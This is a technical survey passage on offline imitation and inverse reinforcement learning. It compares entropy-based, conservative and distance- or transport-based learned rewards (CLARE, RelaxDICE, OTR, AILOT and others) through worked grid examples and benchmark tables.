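*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Usually many rewards do, and in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed using entropy to choose among them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the version in general use. The user first chooses *features*, numbers that describe a state and action, such as how far the drawer is open. The method then searches for the policy with the highest action entropy among those whose expected feature totals equal the expert's.

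The solution provides a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that maximises the current reward plus action entropy.
2. Raise the weight of each feature whose total is higher for the expert than for this policy, and lower the weight of each feature whose total is higher for the policy.

Earlier versions used the entropy of whole trajectories, which also counts randomness in the environment. A robot could then gain entropy by stepping onto a slippery floor, where its movement is hard to predict. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the action-based version removes the entropy that comes from the environment. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still relies on the same principle.

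An off-expert trajectory doesn't automatically get a low reward under this method, because the policy has to match the expert's features, not its states. Suppose the expert always approaches a drawer from the right. If the only feature is whether the drawer is open, an approach from the left gets the same reward. But if another feature counts the steps spent to the left of the handle, the expert's total is 0. A maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, so its total stays above 0 and training keeps lowering that feature's weight. The result therefore depends on which features the user chooses before training.

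Gleave and Toyer also note that rewards can explain the demonstrations equally well but lead to different best policies, which may differ only in states the expert never visited. Maximising entropy selects one of these explanations but adds no information about what works in those states.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures imitation by KL(expert, learner) over trajectories, which averages over the expert's behaviour. If a learner behaves exactly like the expert 80% of the time and otherwise takes a route the expert never used, its divergence in this direction is −log 0.8, or 0.22. In the opposite direction, which gave rise to the log-density reward, the divergence is infinite. The heavy penalty for unfamiliar behaviour therefore comes partly from the choice of divergence.

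### What the bonus does in experiments

Kim and colleagues' method, neural density imitation, estimates the density of the expert's state-action pairs from a single demonstration. The learner then practises with the log-density as its reward. Occupancy entropy is hard to compute, so the method maximises a lower bound on it, made up of action entropy and a term for how well one state predicts the next. The researchers varied the weight of the second term. The table gives the average returns on two tasks. The figures in brackets measure how much the policy's actions differed from the expert's, on a scale where a random policy scores 1.

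| Weight of the second term | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5,697 (0.32) | 5,752 (0.41) |
| 0.005 | 4,511 (0.17) | 5,305 (0.12) |
| 0.1 | 103 (1.41) | 142 (0.89) |
| Expert | 4,142 | 5,417 |

The middle weight gave the closest imitation, and the highest weight ruined performance. With the lowest weight, the HalfCheetah robot imitated the expert less closely but ran faster than the expert did. Kim and colleagues explain that the policy concentrated on the expert's most typical behaviour. In four of the five tasks, the estimated density also rose with forward speed on randomly chosen states and actions outside the demonstration.

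This is good evidence that a peaked reward can favour behaviour better than the expert's. It worked because the robot's most typical behaviour was fast running, which the task also rewards. Exaggerating the typical behaviour of a demonstrator who keeps pausing would be less useful. The density estimate can also have false peaks, and the policy for a four-legged robot got stuck at them with one of the two density models.

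Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, subtract a penalty for crowded behaviour from the reward itself. They extend RED, which scores familiarity by prediction error, with a second predictor trained on the learner's own behaviour. In one version, the reward is

ζ·exp(−σ·bE) − (1 − ζ)·exp(−σ·bL),

where bE and bL measure how unfamiliar a state-action pair is relative to the expert's data and the learner's. With ζ = 0.9, a pair familiar only from the expert's data earns 0.9, and one familiar from both earns 0.8. A pair that is new to both earns 0, and one familiar only from the learner's behaviour earns −0.1.

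When a learner starts far from the expert, RED's rewards would all be close to zero, and the penalty gives the learner a reason to try something else. The researchers report faster learning in simple tasks and better performance in complex ones. But ζ is usually close to 1, so a new route earns only slightly more reward than a familiar failure and much less than anything the expert did. Offline, the second predictor would have to train on the unlabelled data, which risks penalising successes hidden in that data, as in Noise-Guided Transport.

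*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by rewarding departures from the expert. It adds two bonuses to a classifier reward. The first raises state entropy by rewarding states far from the learner's other recent states. The second rewards transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly, whereas RED gives more reward when the prediction error is small.

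Zhao and colleagues trained learners that exceeded the expert's performance on some Atari games and simulated robots, but they acknowledge that curiosity bonuses may lead to an objective that the demonstrations don't imply. An offline learner with the same bonus could not test what happens when it departs from the demonstrations.

### The missing term in TGE

In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, Qu, Li and Zhang (2026) use entropy to justify an offline reward. Their method, TGE, rewards closeness to the demonstrations in a learned representation. They set out to match the policy's distribution to the expert's, but minimise only the cross-entropy, which they estimate from the distances between the policy's states and the nearest expert states.

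That is a different aim. Rearranging the earlier identity gives

H(q, p) = KL(q, p) + H(q),

so minimising the cross-entropy also reduces the policy's own entropy. In the three-state example, the best policy would again stay in the first state. To match the expert, TGE would need a bonus for distance from the policy's own nearest states, like the state-entropy bonus that Zhao and colleagues use.

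The omission is an error in the justification, but it may do little harm in practice. TGE's offline learner stays close to recorded actions, which makes it harder for the policy to collapse onto one state. Staying near the expert's most typical behaviour can also be good for the task, as the HalfCheetah result shows. An entropy bonus also would not help the learner identify which unfamiliar recordings were successful.

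### The spread of reward values

Entropy can also measure how widely a learned reward's values are spread over a dataset, but this does not show how varied the policy's behaviour is.

A very narrow spread is a problem because errors in the value estimates can hide small differences in reward. Qu and colleagues found that a reward with tightly bunched values gave worse results than one with a wider spread, and they attribute this to the clearer learning signal that a wider spread gives.

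But a wide spread doesn't make the ranking correct. Swapping the labels of successful and failed steps reverses the ranking but leaves the set of reward values, and therefore its entropy, unchanged. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the spread without changing the ranking. TGE did poorly on some robot-hand tasks, and Qu and colleagues suggest that its similarity measure may reflect the phase of the task more than success. If so, a failed attempt to turn a door handle could earn a high reward for resembling the expert at the same stage, even if rewards vary widely over the dataset.

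## Why are learned rewards made conservative, and when is it too much?

A learned reward can be too high as well as too low away from the demonstrations, and an offline learner cannot try an overrated action to discover the mistake. In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this *reward extrapolation error*, where a reward fitted to a few expert states fails to describe the task elsewhere and misleads the policy.

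Choosing the option with the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 useless actions each have a true reward of 0, and their learned rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 100 scores will average about 1.25, which is more than the score of a successful action correctly labelled 1. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this problem in language models that write several answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. The reward is reliable only for typical answers, so the method steers the choice away from unusual ones. It detects them with random network distillation, the technique behind RED.

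The usual remedy in offline imitation is to make the reward *conservative*, meaning deliberately low where data are scarce. Azad and colleagues do this with negative sampling in SR-Reward. In two methods from 2023, how conservative the reward is depends on how well the learner can predict an action's effects.

### CLARE's weights

CLARE first trains several neural networks on all the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. These networks form a *world model*, a learned simulator in which the policy can practise without new data. Training then alternates between two steps:

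1. Improve the policy by letting it practise in the world model with the current reward.
2. Lower the reward for steps that the policy takes in the world model. Raise it for steps in the expert data and, with chosen weights, for steps in all the recordings.

To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's average reward per step can fall below the expert's. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

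gap ≤ C·(average model error) + 2·D(policy, expert data) + 2·D(expert data, expert),

where C = 2γ/(1 − γ). D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The model error is this distance between the true and predicted next states, averaged over the steps that the policy takes in the world model. The second term compares the policy's occupancy in the world model with the expert data. The third compares the expert data with the expert's full occupancy, so it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

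The bound is lower for policies that follow the expert and stay where the world model is accurate. It rises with every departure from the expert data, because the true reward could be anything within its range. Approaching the drawer from the left therefore raises the bound even if it works just as well. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, C is 198, so an average model error of 1% adds 1.98 to the bound, while the gap itself can never exceed 2.

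In practice, CLARE measures uncertainty by the spread of the networks' predictions, and the user sets a threshold. Expert steps above the threshold lose their weight, which CLARE shares equally among all steps below it, expert or not. Suppose there are 5,000 expert steps, each with a weight of 1, and 5,000 other steps, and 1,000 of each kind are above the threshold. The expert steps above the threshold lose a total weight of 1,000, so each of the 8,000 steps below it gains an eighth.

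| Source of the step | Uncertainty | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| expert | low | 1.125 |
| other recordings | low | 0.125 |
| either | high | 0 |

A step outside the expert demonstrations can therefore get a positive weight, but only because the world model predicts it well. A useful approach from the left and a pull at the wrong drawer get the same weight of 0.125 if the model predicts them equally well.

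Yue and colleagues tested CLARE with 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 random ones. Its return on Walker2d was 2,874, and the next best method reached 257. It also had the highest return on Hopper, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot. One of the methods compared with CLARE used an offline algorithm with pessimistic value estimates inside ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Its return never exceeded 114 in twelve tests, so pessimism about values was evidently not enough to make up for a bad reward.

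A lower threshold makes CLARE more cautious, which improved performance in a test with only expert data. With mixed data, more caution also moves weight to the other recordings. If 4,000 steps of each kind were above the threshold in the example, the remaining expert steps would have a weight of 3 and the remaining steps from the other recordings a weight of 2. CLARE would then imitate the mixture almost as much as the expert.

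### Caution in the world model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, apply the caution while the policy plans. Their method is *offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning*. It looks for the reward whose best cautious policy gives the highest probability to the expert's actions. That policy practises in a world model and maximises the discounted sum of

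r(s, a) + U(s, a) + action entropy,

where U is a negative number that grows in size with the model's uncertainty. Each update raises the reward along an expert trajectory and lowers it along a trajectory that the current policy produces in the world model.

The penalty U depends on how well the recordings cover a step, whether or not the expert took it. If many recordings show the drawer being approached from the left, U hardly discourages that approach. But if the policy approaches from the left more often than the expert does, the updates lower the reward for doing so, provided the reward network can distinguish the two sides. The method therefore still favours policies that resemble the expert.

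Zeng and colleagues prove that the recordings need to cover only the states and actions the expert visits. With enough such data, the learned reward explains the expert's choices almost as well as the best available reward would. This makes data collection much easier, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the reward for any other behaviour.

On HalfCheetah with the medium-expert dataset, Zeng and colleagues' method had an average return of 11,231, close to the expert's 12,175. Cloning the expert data reached 4,472 and CLARE 623. Zeng and colleagues explain that when expert data are a small part of the total, CLARE matches the data as a whole and fails to imitate the expert. On Hopper with medium data, however, their method reached 2,453, below cloning at 2,801 and CLARE at 3,015.

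They also used the reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay dataset. Offline reinforcement learning with these labels did about as well as with a reward learned directly on medium-replay. So the reward was useful on recordings from other policies, although they did not test whether it gave high values to good behaviour that looked unlike the expert's.

*BiCQL-ML* (2025) removes the world model from this approach. While it learns the reward, it estimates values with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. This is meant to make reward learning more stable and require less computation. How conservative the method is again depends on what the dataset covers.

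### How caution adds up

An offline learner that uses conservative reward labels is usually pessimistic about values as well, and many algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for the pessimistic values:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (expected value of the next state) − Γ(s, a),

where Γ is a penalty that grows with uncertainty. The resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

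A trajectory in the unlabelled data can be far from every expert demonstration and still be well covered by the dataset, because many recordings contain the same steps. A conservative reward undervalues such a trajectory, but pessimism about values should penalize it very little.

The earlier grid example shows how the two kinds of caution interact. It has 10 recordings of the expert's detour, 45 of the faster shortcut and 45 of a stall at (0,1). A common penalty for an action with n recordings is c/√n, where c sets how strong the pessimism is. Over five steps, the penalties add up to 1.40c for the detour, 0.66c for the shortcut and 0.43c for the stall. The table shows the undiscounted rewards minus these penalties.

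| Trajectory | Classifier reward, c = 0 | Classifier reward, c = 1 | Classifier reward, c = 3 | True reward, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 3.43 | 2.03 | −0.77 | −3.20 |
| Shortcut | 1.22 | 0.57 | −0.75 | 1.03 |
| Stall | 1.49 | 1.06 | 0.19 | −1.30 |

Pessimism alone ranks the shortcut above the detour because the shortcut has more recordings. At c = 3, the shortcut still scores highest under the true reward, but under the classifier reward the stall scores highest, ahead of both routes that reach the goal. The stall is a common failure and its reward is not particularly low, so neither kind of caution rules it out.

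Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions can strengthen the effect. If a method maximises value minus α times the KL divergence from those actions, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

(share of recorded actions in that state) × exp(Q/α).

At (0,1), the recordings contain 180 decisions to stay and 10 to move on, so the policy chooses both equally often only when moving on is worth α·log 18 (about 2.9α) more than staying.

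Extreme pessimism can leave a learner unable to distinguish success from failure. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a learner that must pick a good answer from two candidates. The training data are consistent with one reward function that scores them 1 and 0 and another that scores them 0 and 1. A pessimistic learner that assigns each answer its lowest possible reward gives both 0 and has no basis for choosing. The same problem arises with two unfamiliar ways of handling a drawer if the data don't show which one works.

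*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can make language models exploit errors in a learned reward more when they later learn online. A robot that never practises after training is a different case, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a stronger penalty is safer.

### Loosening the match to the data

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, argue that some methods stay too close to the unlabelled data. With q, p and u again standing for the occupancies of the policy, the expert and the unlabelled data, these methods maximise

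−KL(q, p) − α·Ω(q, u),

where the first term rewards matching the expert and Ω penalises departures from the unlabelled data. An earlier method, DemoDICE, uses KL(q, u) for Ω, which is zero only if the policy reproduces the unlabelled data exactly. When most of those recordings are poor, even the best possible policy incurs a large penalty. Reducing α lowers this penalty, but it also weakens the protection against actions that the data don't cover.

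Their method, RelaxDICE, lets the policy repeat a rare behaviour much more often than the recordings do. It penalises the ratio w = q/u only where the ratio exceeds a bound β. The relaxed divergence is

Ω(q, u) = Σ u·f(w),

where

- f(w) = (1 + log β)(w − 1) if w is below β,
- f(w) = w log w + β − 1 − log β if w is at least β.

The average of w over the unlabelled data is always 1, because the policy's shares add up to 1. So if w stays below β everywhere, the first line averages to zero and there is no penalty.

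Suppose a useful behaviour makes up 5% of the unlabelled data and a policy does only that. The policy's ratio w is 20 for that behaviour and 0 for the rest. The exact penalty KL(q, u) is log 20, or about 3.0. The relaxed penalty is 0.19 if β is 10, and 0 if β is 20. A policy that did something absent from the data would still incur an infinite penalty under either version.

Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy minimises the relaxed penalty if its w is at most β. It minimises the exact penalty only if the unlabelled data have the same occupancy as the best policy. In practice, RelaxDICE sets β from the largest density ratios that a classifier estimates between expert and unlabelled data.

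RelaxDICE did better than DemoDICE in 20 of the 22 combinations of task and dataset tested. In the running tasks, the learner had one expert trajectory and a larger set that mixed expert steps with random ones. The table gives normalised scores for two robots.

| Expert steps per random step | Ant, RelaxDICE | Ant, DemoDICE | HalfCheetah, RelaxDICE | HalfCheetah, DemoDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 91.9 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
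| 0.15 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| 0.10 | 58.7 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 32.9 |
| 0.05 | 43.2 | −5.3 | 13.3 | 10.5 |

The improvement is clear on Ant and slight on HalfCheetah. The lowest Ant score has a wide 95% interval of ±41 points. A variant that first reweights the unlabelled data towards the expert did best in 18 of the 22 cases. The better of the two versions in each case beat DemoDICE by more than 30% on average. But the researchers searched for the variant's settings separately, and acknowledge that tuning without trying policies in the environment is an unsolved problem. Plain RelaxDICE was much less sensitive to α than DemoDICE.

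These results show that matching poor data closely can hold back imitation. They don't show that RelaxDICE assigns value to new routes, because the useful recordings came from the same source as the demonstration. RelaxDICE loosens the constraint to stay close to the dataset, but its objective still contains KL(q, p), which penalises any behaviour that the expert never showed.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have continued to look for more selective forms of caution. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) introduces DOSER, which uses a diffusion model to detect actions outside the data and regulates them selectively instead of penalising them all alike. DOSER was competitive with earlier algorithms on expert datasets and stronger on random ones. Those tests used true rewards, so the gains might be smaller for a learner with conservative reward labels.

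### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that undervaluing good behaviour may not matter. Many policies trained with plainly wrong rewards still performed well. If an offline learner can succeed without any useful reward, giving some good trajectories low rewards may do little damage.

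The experiments replaced the true rewards in each dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They covered five offline algorithms, 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with about 16,000 agents trained in total. The table gives mean normalised scores over ten runs for ATAC, which trains the policy against a deliberately unfavourable value estimate.

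| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards led to better policies than the true reward did. This is surprising because Hopper's true reward is higher when the robot stays upright and moves forward, so the negated reward penalises both.

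Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism, which gives the learner what they call a *survival instinct*. Actions that lead outside the data have very low estimated values, so the policy learns behaviour that can continue within the data for a long time. Hopper recordings end when the robot falls, and the longest ones come from robots that ran well, so the policy has to keep hopping to stay within the data. Cloning copies individual actions without accounting for where they lead.

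This incentive to continue comes from the low value of leaving the data and exists even when every recorded reward is negative, unlike the survival bias caused by positive classifier rewards.

Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The data cover every state and action that the best policy uses.
- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic.
- The data have a *positive bias*. Any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true reward.

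The learned policy then has a true return close to the best possible and rarely leaves the data. Li and colleagues define the strength of the bias as 1/ε, where ε is the largest loss of true return among policies that are best for one of the wrong rewards while staying within the data. The bias is infinite if no such policy loses any true return.

The argument depends largely on the third condition, which assumes that doing well on the wrong reward within the data is good enough. The proof is more informative in showing that pessimism keeps the policy within the data. Li and colleagues also identify situations in which the third condition holds. One is a dataset from the best policy, where copying that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Another is a dataset in which longer trajectories are closer to the best possible return, a property they call *length bias*.

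Length bias can come from how people record data. In the Meta-World tests, each dataset had 10 trajectories from a scripted policy and 100 from noisy versions of it. Episodes ended at success, with a signal that the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, while failed episodes stopped after 500 steps. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zeros and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. On drawer opening, replacing true rewards with zeros lowered ATAC's success rate from 72% to 35%, while cloning succeeded 88% of the time.

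Two details of the experiments make wrong rewards look more harmless than they would be in ordinary use. In the datasets with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions where Hopper and Walker2d fall, because otherwise the policy could stay within the data by falling. Doing this requires knowing what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by measuring true performance, which a user without the true rewards could not do.

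The result also depends on the algorithm. On walker2d-medium, conservative Q-learning scored 81 with true rewards and 2 with zero rewards. Deleting the recorded falls explains much of this drop, because the algorithm also scored 2 with true rewards and no recorded falls. ATAC's score barely changed when the falls were missing.

### Where a bad reward shows

A good score with a learned reward is weak evidence about the reward if a constant reward would have done nearly as well. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), another widely used offline algorithm, scored 57 on hopper-medium with true rewards and 53 with all rewards set to zero. IQL could hardly score much below 53 there even with a reward that undervalued every useful departure from the expert. On hopper-medium-replay, it scored 61 with true rewards and 17 with zeros, so comparing reward labels on that dataset is far more informative.

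Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias of a dataset by training on the three wrong rewards and calculating

best return / (best return − lowest of the three returns).

If 100 is the best normalised score, ATAC scores about 11.8 on hopper-medium and 1.7 on halfcheetah-medium-expert. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, so pessimism does not steer the learner towards the good runs. The wrong rewards left ATAC scoring well below cloning.

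Some researchers now include such a check. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL with the true rewards and with all rewards set to zero, to provide reference scores for its learned rewards. The paper notes that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward when the data contain only expert demonstrations. Qu and colleagues also compare TGE with a uniform-reward baseline.

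More varied data can make a poor reward more harmful, because the policy can choose among more behaviours without leaving the data. Li and colleagues found that policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones on the medium-replay datasets of Hopper and Walker2d, which come from many different policies. Adding a large unlabelled dataset to a few demonstrations may therefore provide useful alternatives, but it also makes the learner more dependent on reward labels accurate enough to distinguish them.

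Undervaluation should therefore be easiest to detect in data with many safe but unsuccessful options. The stall in the grid is one such option, because the robot can wait at (0,1) indefinitely without leaving the data. With zero rewards and a penalty of c/√n, the stall scores −0.43c, the shortcut −0.66c and the detour −1.40c, so the penalty alone would make the robot wait. A comparable robot dataset would include many full-length recordings in which the arm holds the drawer handle and never pulls, along with successful approaches that the expert did not demonstrate.

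## Do distance-based rewards value off-expert behaviour better?

Distance-based rewards are also highest at the expert's own behaviour, so none of them can score a new route above an exact copy of the demonstration, however good the route is. They may still be better at distinguishing between kinds of unfamiliar behaviour. The ideal classifier reward is 0 wherever the expert never went, while a distance-based reward can be higher for behaviour close to the expert's than for behaviour far from it. Distance-based rewards also need no negative examples, so training does not treat hidden successes as failures.

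*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), argues that distances are most useful when the learner's behaviour and the expert's barely overlap. A classifier's output can then be almost constant, which gives the learner little guidance, but a distance still measures how far apart the two behaviours are. How much this helps with off-expert trajectories depends on what the method compares and how quickly the reward falls as the distance grows.

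### What each method compares

OTR, the method of Luo and colleagues, compares a whole recorded trajectory with a whole demonstration. It gives every state in a trajectory an equal weight and finds the cheapest way to move the weights of the recording onto those of the demonstration. This is an *optimal transport* problem. If c(sₜ, eⱼ) is the cost of moving from recorded state sₜ to expert state eⱼ, and μ(t, j) is the weight that the cheapest plan moves between them, the reward is

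r(sₜ) = −Σⱼ c(sₜ, eⱼ)·μ(t, j).

Each expert state has to receive its full share of weight, so a recording that leaves out part of the demonstration is penalised. For the cost, Luo and colleagues use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two state vectors. They then pass the result through an exponential function, which keeps the final reward between 0 and 5.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, compare one transition at a time. Their method looks up the expert transition nearest to the recorded one, measures the distance d between them, and sets

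r = α·exp(−β·d/|A|),

where |A| is the number of dimensions of the action. In the running tasks, α is 1 and β is 0.5. There is no network to train, and the recordings can be in fragments.

TGE, the method of Qu and colleagues, compares stretches of 32 steps. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from such stretches of the unlabelled data, and its encoder then turns each stretch into a vector z of length 1. The reward for the state at the start of a stretch is

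r = −(1/m)·Σₖ log(1 + ‖z − zₖ‖),

where the sum runs over the m = 10 nearest stretches of the demonstration.

### How quickly the reward falls

The table compares the two functions of distance, leaving out SEABO's division by |A|.

| Distance d | exp(−0.5d) | −log(1 + d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −1.79 |
| 10 | 0.007 | −2.40 |

Reducing the distance to the expert from 10 to 5 raises the exponential reward by less than 0.08 and the logarithmic reward by 0.61, so the logarithmic reward gives more guidance far from the expert. The difference is smaller in SEABO itself, which divides the distance by the number of action dimensions. Walker2d has six, so the reward at a distance of 10 is still 0.43.

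For a single step, both functions give a higher reward to whichever transition is nearer to the expert, but they can rank whole trajectories differently. The exponential reward can fall by at most 1 on any step, so one step at a distance of 10 loses 0.99, less than the 1.18 lost over three steps at a distance of 1. With the logarithmic reward, the single distant step loses more, 2.40 compared with 2.08. The exponential reward therefore favours a short, drastic recovery, while the logarithmic reward favours a long route that stays close to the expert's.

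The rewards also differ in sign. When episodes can end early, the positive exponential rewards can cause survival bias, and the logarithmic ones, which are never positive, can cause termination bias. In D4RL's AntMaze task, Luo and colleagues subtract 2 from every reward, and Chaudhary and Behera subtract 3 in ReLOAD.

Qu and colleagues compared a Gaussian function of distance with the logarithm on Walker2d and Hopper data. The Gaussian reward, which did worse, was tightly bunched: it gave expert data values near 1 and poorer data values close to those.

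They attribute the logarithm's wider spread to its slow decay. But TGE's vectors all have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and the logarithm's slow decay beyond that distance has no effect. The wider spread may instead come from small distances to the expert. A standard Gaussian, exp(−d²/2), is flat at its peak and drops by only 0.015 between distances of 0.1 and 0.2, while the logarithmic reward drops by 0.087. If so, the experiment is evidence that the logarithm distinguishes more sharply among expert-like recordings, but it provides little evidence about very unfamiliar ones.

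### Distances on the grid

In the earlier grid example, the expert takes a five-step detour to the goal, while an open shortcut takes three steps. A common failure is to stall on the detour's first square. The table adds a second failure, which follows the detour to (3,1), next to the goal, and waits there on the last step. The nearest-neighbour columns use the distance from each square to the closest square in the demonstration. The transport column uses city-block distance (the number of moves between two squares) and adds up the rewards before any exponential is applied.

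| Trajectory | Nearest neighbour, exp(−0.5d) | Nearest neighbour, −log(1 + d) | Optimal transport | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 4.21 | −1.39 | −1.4 | 3 |
| Stall at (0,1) | 5 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Stall at (3,1) | 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

With nearest neighbours, both stalls get the highest possible score because all their squares appear in the demonstration. No other function of distance can fix this, since the distances are all 0. The shortcut still wrongly scores below the stalls, though by less than with the classifier reward or the reward of 1 on any expert square.

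SEABO compares transitions instead of single states, which helps a little. The expert never waits, so waiting no longer matches the demonstration exactly. If the distance covers both the square a robot leaves and the one it enters, the detour scores 5, the stall at (0,1) 3.43 and the shortcut 2.69. The shortcut now loses some reward on every step, including its waits at the goal, where the demonstration ends.

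Optimal transport ranks the shortcut above the stall at (0,1). The stalled robot's single square is matched to all five expert squares, which are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 moves away, so the average distance is 2. For the shortcut, the shortest possible matching totals seven moves, an average of 1.4. This improves on the classifier, which scored the stall higher.

The improvement depends on where the failure happens. A robot that stops one square short of the goal has covered nearly the whole demonstration and loses only 0.2, so it scores far above the shortcut. Even a robot that stops at (1,1), the second square of the detour, scores −1.2, which is still better than the shortcut. Transport penalises a trajectory for the part of the expert's route it leaves out, and the shortcut leaves out more than most failures do.

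Zhu and colleagues describe *partial* transport, which moves only a chosen fraction of the weight. It suits demonstrations that contain mistakes or steps a learner need not copy. On the grid, moving only 80% of the weight reduces the shortcut's loss from 1.4 to 0.6. But the stall at (3,1) then gets a perfect score of 0, because the plan leaves out the goal, the one expert square the stall missed.

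Ordinary transport also ignores the order of events, which Zhu and colleagues call a "bag of states" view. Suppose a recording shows an arm pushing an open drawer shut along the exact path the expert used to open it. If the states contain positions but no velocities, OTR gives this recording a perfect score.

The transport reward can also affect stitching, because it is assigned to a step in a particular recording and the same move can earn different amounts in different recordings. On the grid, the first move of a stall is identical to the expert's, but it earns −0.4 because the transport plan treats all five steps at that square alike. The same move earns 0 in the detour. An offline learner averages the two, so a good opening can lose value because of what the robot did later.

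### Choosing the distance

Zhu and colleagues call the cost function the main modelling choice in these methods. A raw distance between states adds up differences in joint angles, speeds and positions, so the quantity with the largest numbers dominates. The distance to the expert's state can be small even when the robot cannot open a drawer, for example because its gripper is one centimetre short of the handle. It can also be large when the robot is able to open the drawer, as when the gripper holds the handle firmly but the elbow points the other way.

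In *Align Your Intents*, Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024) note that OTR's results can vary drastically with the cost function. Their method, AILOT, first learns a distance from the unlabelled data. A network estimates the number of steps from one state to another, depending on what the robot is trying to do, and part of that network provides a vector ψ(s) for each state. In their tests, the squared distance between two such vectors grew almost in proportion to the number of steps between the states. The squared distance between the raw states did not rise steadily, perhaps because a running robot returns to a similar posture with every stride.

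AILOT then solves the same transport problem as OTR, with the cost

c = ‖ψ(sᵢ) − ψ(eⱼ)‖² + ‖ψ(sᵢ₊ₖ) − ψ(eⱼ₊ₖ)‖².

The second term compares where the recording and the demonstration are k steps later. This restores some information about the order of states, so a closing drawer no longer matches an opening one. AILOT also skips the part of the demonstration before the expert state nearest to the recording's start, so a robot that starts halfway along the expert's path isn't penalised for missing the first half.

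In a maze, distance in steps works better than raw distance, which treats two points on either side of a wall as close together. But counting steps still values the grid's shortcut below the stall at (3,1), because the number of steps from the shortcut to the expert's route doesn't measure how far it is from the goal. City-block distance already counts steps on an open grid, and adding the second term with k = 1 leaves the shortcut at −2.4 and the stall at −0.6.

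Another learned distance comes from Liu, Zu and colleagues (2023), in *CLUE*. Their network compresses each state-action pair into a vector z, from which it can reconstruct the action if it also knows the state. The reward is

r = exp(−c·‖z_E − z‖²),

where z_E is the average vector of the expert data and c is a constant. An extra training term pulls all the expert vectors towards a single point. Without it, expert and other data overlapped in a maze dataset, and the policies did considerably worse.

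CLUE's extra term pulls the expert data together, which makes the method more like a classifier than its formula suggests. A network that memorised the demonstrations could satisfy the term by mapping them to one point and similar unlabelled successes somewhere else. Bobrin and colleagues also raise the concern that demonstrations may not fit on one point if the expert solves the task in several distinct ways. CLUE would then need to group the demonstrations first.

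AILOT's paper is ambiguous on the same issue. In the text, each step gets the highest of its rewards across several demonstrations, but in the pseudocode it gets the lowest. To earn high rewards, a recording has to resemble only one of the expert's solutions if the highest is used, but all of them if the lowest is used. If the demonstrations vary, this could matter more than the choice of distance.

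### The benchmark totals

Chaudhary and Behera compare ReLOAD with OTR, CLUE, AILOT and the classifier method ORIL on nine D4RL running datasets. Each total in the table is the sum of nine normalised scores.

| Method | Source of the reward | hopper-medium | Nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIL | classifier | 96.3 | 433.6 |
| OTR | transport between states | 78.7 | 685.6 |
| CLUE | distance to one point in a learned space | 78.3 | 714.5 |
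| AILOT | transport in a learned space | 82.2 | 732.8 |
| ReLOAD | prediction error of a network trained on the expert | 78.7 | 733.2 |
| True rewards | – | 66.2 | 692.4 |

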